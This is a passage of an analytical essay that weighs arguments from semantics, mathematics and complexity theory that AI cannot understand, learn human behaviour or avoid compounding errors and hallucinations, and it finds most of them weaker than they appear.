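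Searle's argument allows for any improvement in translation, so no improvement could refute it. It also shouldn't change a forecast of what machines will do, which means its likelihood ratio in the earlier calculation is 1. Bender and Koller cite Searle but disagree with him here, because they expect a system with only text to eventually fail in a way people can detect. Their position is more useful to a forecaster because evidence could show it to be wrong.

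Recent writers who deny that language models understand often concede that the models perform well. *The brain was never just a language model*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, grants that they read, write, reason and argue with uncanny fluency. It compares them to a deaf concert pianist who reads a score perfectly but never hears the music, and contrasts them with the brain, which constantly combines sight, touch, balance and sound. This reasonably describes a difference between brains and text models, but it gives no reason to expect a text model to translate a newspaper article badly.

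On the other side, Masley (2026) argues in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. Where they do, he thinks they depend only on information being available to many parts of the mind at once, and that current models can replicate this. He doesn't claim that the models feel anything. So "understand" may partly mean different things in the two arguments, with Masley referring to what a system can do with information and the pianist example referring to a connection to the senses.

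Mitchell, who studied under Hofstadter, told Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* in August 2026 that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could achieve so much. Her surprise is evidence that even experts judged poorly which tasks require understanding, but not that the models understand.

Better evidence on that might come from inside the models. In 2018 Hofstadter complained that nobody was trying to give translation programs internal structures that could be called ideas. Bender and Koller acknowledge that networks trained on text develop structures that reflect grammar and similarity of meaning, though they think these fall well short of meaning itself. Researchers can look for richer structures, as the author in *AI & Society* recommends. Translation scores can't replace that work, because systems with and without such structures might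 translate a page equally well.

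## Present arguments from mathematics and computation

Bender and Koller's conclusion depends on how they define meaning. Other critics argue from mathematics that AI systems can never match people, or can never be reliable. A correct theorem establishes what follows from its assumptions, but applying it to AI also requires showing that those assumptions fit real machines and tasks. This second step is usually the weak point in the five arguments discussed here.

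### Complex systems and perfect models

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate a case they first made in a 2022 book. They hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the whole range of human abilities, is mathematically impossible. The argument has four premises:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living person in a natural and social environment.
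2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.
3. Computers can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. A machine could match human intelligence only with an adequate model of the whole system.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can get the equations for a brain's behaviour, or measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles involved. Their argument does not concern the speed of computers. They are materialists, and they don't claim that the behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had the right equations.

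Landgrebe and Smith rely on the mathematics of ergodicity. In 1931 George Birkhoff proved that in an ergodic system, the average over one long history equals the average over all the states the system can be in. A long enough record of such a system is therefore a good guide to it. They borrow a simple example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, money grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the time loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, the average across players is about 130 times the original stake, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 0.5% of it left.

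Landgrebe and Smith use learning theory to extend their argument to machines. A program that does well on its training examples is guaranteed to do well later only if the later examples come from the same distribution. Human life is not ergodic, they argue, so the later examples will always differ and the guarantee never applies.

However, learning from the past can work without a guarantee that it will. People also learn from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond sensibly to new situations without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. But they accept that the brain is a physical system, so they need a reason why no machine could do the same. The changing world can't be that reason, because brains and machines both have to deal with it. The gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can have a complete model, in this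 case one line long. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, replies to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* by distinguishing two meanings of "cannot". It can mean that no known method works or that no method could. The book's evidence supports the first meaning, and its wording is often limited to that meaning, as in "any existing form of mathematics". For the second, Landgrebe and Smith mainly cite the size of the breakthrough required and the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport contrasts this with Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Turing showed that such a program would lead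 to a contradiction, and the book contains no comparable proof.

Rapaport also doubts that a machine needs a perfect model. According to the book, self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. He replies that human drivers don't have it, and that a car would be good enough if it caused fewer serious accidents than they do. He compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

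Both objections seem logically sound to me. They also apply to Bar-Hillel, who concluded that a method could not exist because he could not imagine one.

They don't show that AGI is possible. Rapaport himself thought in 2023 that language models only appeared to understand and would need to be combined with other methods.

Landgrebe and Smith dismiss high test scores as evidence against their argument, because a model's training text may contain the answers. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from a popular programming test, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems and signs that several companies' models had been trained on some of the solutions. This is a fair criticism of the test, but they concede that it doesn't support their claim of impossibility.

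They also predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (a token is a word or piece of a word). Taken literally, this is false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof could not have been in Claude's training material because nobody had proved the conjecture before.

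Landgrebe and Smith may mean sequences of an unfamiliar kind, and mathematics suits machines because its rules don't change. The proof is therefore little evidence about how machines will perform in a changing social world. But a prediction is hard to test if it doesn't specify which new situations machines will fail to handle.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

Guerzhoy (2026) sorted well-known sceptical arguments by the limit they appeal to in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. A surprising number rested on the claim that a machine could carry out a task but could not learn it from a feasible amount of data.

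*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, presents a proof of such a claim. It imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and has perfect data and every learning method that anyone will ever invent. The data are pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it, drawn from a distribution D. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

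Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation. If five of 100 behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the descriptions get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time. The task is still intractable according to the theorem, which means that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n.

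The proof builds on Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). Hirahara considered sources that produce strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. For some sources, a short program predicts every label, while for others no program of that length, or even somewhat longer, does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Hirahara proved that telling these two kinds of source apart is NP-hard, meaning that a fast way of doing it would give a fast way of solving every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

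Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on data from one of Hirahara's sources and test the resulting program on fresh data. She would classify the source as predictable if the program did better than random guessing, and as unpredictable otherwise. Her method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she has no such method.

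Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the proof. Dr Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof runs it on data from an arbitrary source. A method that learns human behaviour may fail on Hirahara's sources, in which case the proof reaches no contradiction. If the method has to work on every source, the theorem holds, but it is then about learning any kind of data, not human behaviour in particular.

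The same proof would show that no program can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that a neural network learned to sort well in 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell dark photographs from bright ones. Human behaviour, like photographs, has a lot of structure. For instance, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A learning method that suits the structure can succeed where a general one fails.

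Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically and showing that it is hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers one possibility, that people can encrypt messages by hand with a secret key, producing text that nobody can predict without it. But being unable to guess a secret key is not an interesting failure. He doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour, only that the question is open.

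Hirahara's hard cases also limit program length far more tightly than AI training does. As Hirahara notes, ordinary algebra quickly finds a rule that fits the data, and the hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would fit too. The rule found by algebra takes about n bits to write down, where n is the length of the description of a single situation, so the hardness seems to arise only when the program must be shorter than that description. Kimi K2's parameters take up 16 trillion bits, far more than any text it reads at once. Other researchers have proved that, if certain codes are unbreakable, some sources are hard to learn even when the program can be any practical length, but nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles those sources.

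Van Rooij and colleagues infer that today's AI systems fail even the theorem's very low standard, however impressive they look. Translation is a good test of this because they apply the result to language as well as to the mind as a whole. A random string of letters is almost never an acceptable translation, so chance performance is close to zero, and current systems do far better. The theorem allows success on short inputs and rules it out only as inputs get longer, but it gives no length at which failure must begin. Van Rooij and colleagues also expected careful tests to show that AI systems behave differently from people. They were right, but a system can behave differently from people and still perform far above chance.

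### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued in talks since 2023 that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. They write one token at a time, and each token has some probability e of taking the answer off course for good. If the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%.

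The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on its assumptions. One is that an error can't be undone. A model can write a wrong step, notice it and go back, and an agent that writes software can run its program and read the error messages. If it repairs 90% of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting one:

| Share of errors repaired | Lasting errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
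|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold drop in the rate of lasting errors allows tasks ten times as long. The chance of success still declines exponentially with task length, as LeCun said, but the decline can stay small until tasks are far longer than any that people want done.

The other assumption is that every step is equally risky. Suppose the average error rate is still 1% a step, but nine tasks in ten are easy for the model and the tenth is hard. The error rate is 0.01% a step on the easy tasks and 9.91% on the hard ones. The model then completes 99% of the easy 100-step tasks and almost none of the hard ones, so it completes about 89% of all tasks instead of 37%. A model that has made no mistakes in the first 50 steps is probably working on an easy task, so it is less likely to make one in the next 50.

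Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this clustering in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would do this for 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of the families. The five models averaged 86%, so their errors were concentrated in a minority of the questions.

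These were separate answers, not steps in one task, so the result tests LeCun's assumption of independence but not his conclusion. It also supports his practical concern, because a model that looks almost perfect on one try still fails about one family in seven when it has to be right every time. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from visual questions, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. A model that misreads a picture has trouble correcting itself, because it has to check its answer by looking at the picture again with the same weakness.

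The failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the answers right on the 136 questions that the families were built from. All four people who tried a question got it right for 63% of the questions. Nobody asked the same person the same question repeatedly, so no human figure is comparable to the 86%.

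Long tasks test LeCun's conclusion most directly. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens, an agent that made even one uncorrected error per 10,000 tokens on average would succeed only about once in 22,000 attempts. The agents must therefore make far fewer errors than that or correct nearly all of them.

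The Riemann proof is a more extreme case, because it was 17 million lines long and one false step would have invalidated it. Without correction, a model would have needed an error rate of about one line in 25 million to have a 50% chance of success. No model is that accurate, but Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the model can try again until the step is right.

Most work has no checker as good as Lean. Tests catch many software errors but not all, and nothing similar exists for a legal opinion or a business plan. LeCun's argument therefore holds if a system cannot detect its own errors, and it matters less for tasks that are easier to check.

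### Proofs that false output is unavoidable

When a language model presents something false as fact, people usually call it a hallucination. Two papers from 2024 prove, under very different assumptions, that hallucinations are unavoidable.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli count any wrong answer as a hallucination. They prove that for any list of models that a computer can generate, there is a set of questions on which every model makes mistakes. They number the models and the questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 50 then gets question 50 and every later question wrong. A computer could still answer every question correctly by following the rule that produces the correct answers.

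The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers so that the models get them wrong. It doesn't show that any model must be wrong about medicine or the capital of France. The same trick works on people if someone writes down what each person would answer and then defines the correct answer as something else. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof has a similar weakness. It shows that every learner fails at some task, but not that the task is one anyone cares about.

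Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is closer to real use. It concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose a model's training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. A standard statistical rule estimates that about 200 / 1,000, or 20%, of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays the text has not given. A model that imitates the text faithfully will state birthdays for such people about as often. It can only guess them, and a guess is right about once in 365 times. So roughly 20% of the birthdays it states will be false, even if every birthday in the training text is correct.

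The result assumes that the model states birthdays as often as the text does and never declines to answer. A model that gives only the birthdays it has learned, and otherwise says it doesn't know, can avoid false ones. Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues made this point themselves in the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They attributed false answers partly to tests that give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing.

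People avoid the birthday result in the same way, because someone asked for a stranger's birthday normally admits to not knowing it. They still make mistakes, and 9% of their answers to Kelly and colleagues' easy questions were wrong. Neither proof gives a reason to expect machines to make more false statements than people do, and only measurement can show how often each is wrong.

### The hardness assumption that failed

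Arguments from computational difficulty often rest on a conjecture. The best known is that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method for finding those solutions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger conjecture about one such problem, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether the variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition holds. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings. Under the hypothesis, every method takes time that grows exponentially with n, though perhaps more slowly than 2ⁿ.

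Computer scientists had relied on the exponential time hypothesis for about 25 years when OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers soon posted simpler ones. P versus NP remains open, because an algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be slower than polynomial time.

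Of the arguments discussed here, only van Rooij and colleagues' depends on an unproved assumption about hardness:

| Argument | Main assumption | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | A machine needs a model that nobody can obtain | None |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Learning human behaviour is as hard as learning from any source | No fast method for NP problems, even with random choices |
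| LeCun | Errors are independent and permanent | None |
| Xu and colleagues | The correct answers may be chosen to defeat the models | None |
| Kalai and Vempala | The model imitates its text and never declines to answer | None |

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem doesn't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't affect it, but the theorem could easily have depended on that hypothesis. Hirahara's paper also covers a related problem, finding the smallest circuit that fits a partly specified table of inputs and outputs. An earlier proof that this problem is hard assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Hirahara replaced it with one that doesn't. Any argument about AI that relied on the earlier proof would have lost its support in October 2026.

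The refutation does weaken van Rooij and colleagues' claim that human-level learning would consume an "astronomical" amount of resources. Their theorem implies only that the time grows faster than any fixed power of n, which need not be astronomical. A method that takes 2^√n steps meets that condition, but for n = 1,000 it needs about 3 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a main reason to think that NP-hard problems take much longer than this. It no longer supports that view, although the new method for 3-SAT may itself be far slower than 2^√n.

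Guerzhoy suggests that even assuming P differs from NP may beg the question. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing them is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He finds it easier to doubt that P differs from NP than to believe in such luck. A simpler response is to drop the premise that producing such creatures is a hard case. A problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases that matter, and no one has shown that human intelligence is a hard case.
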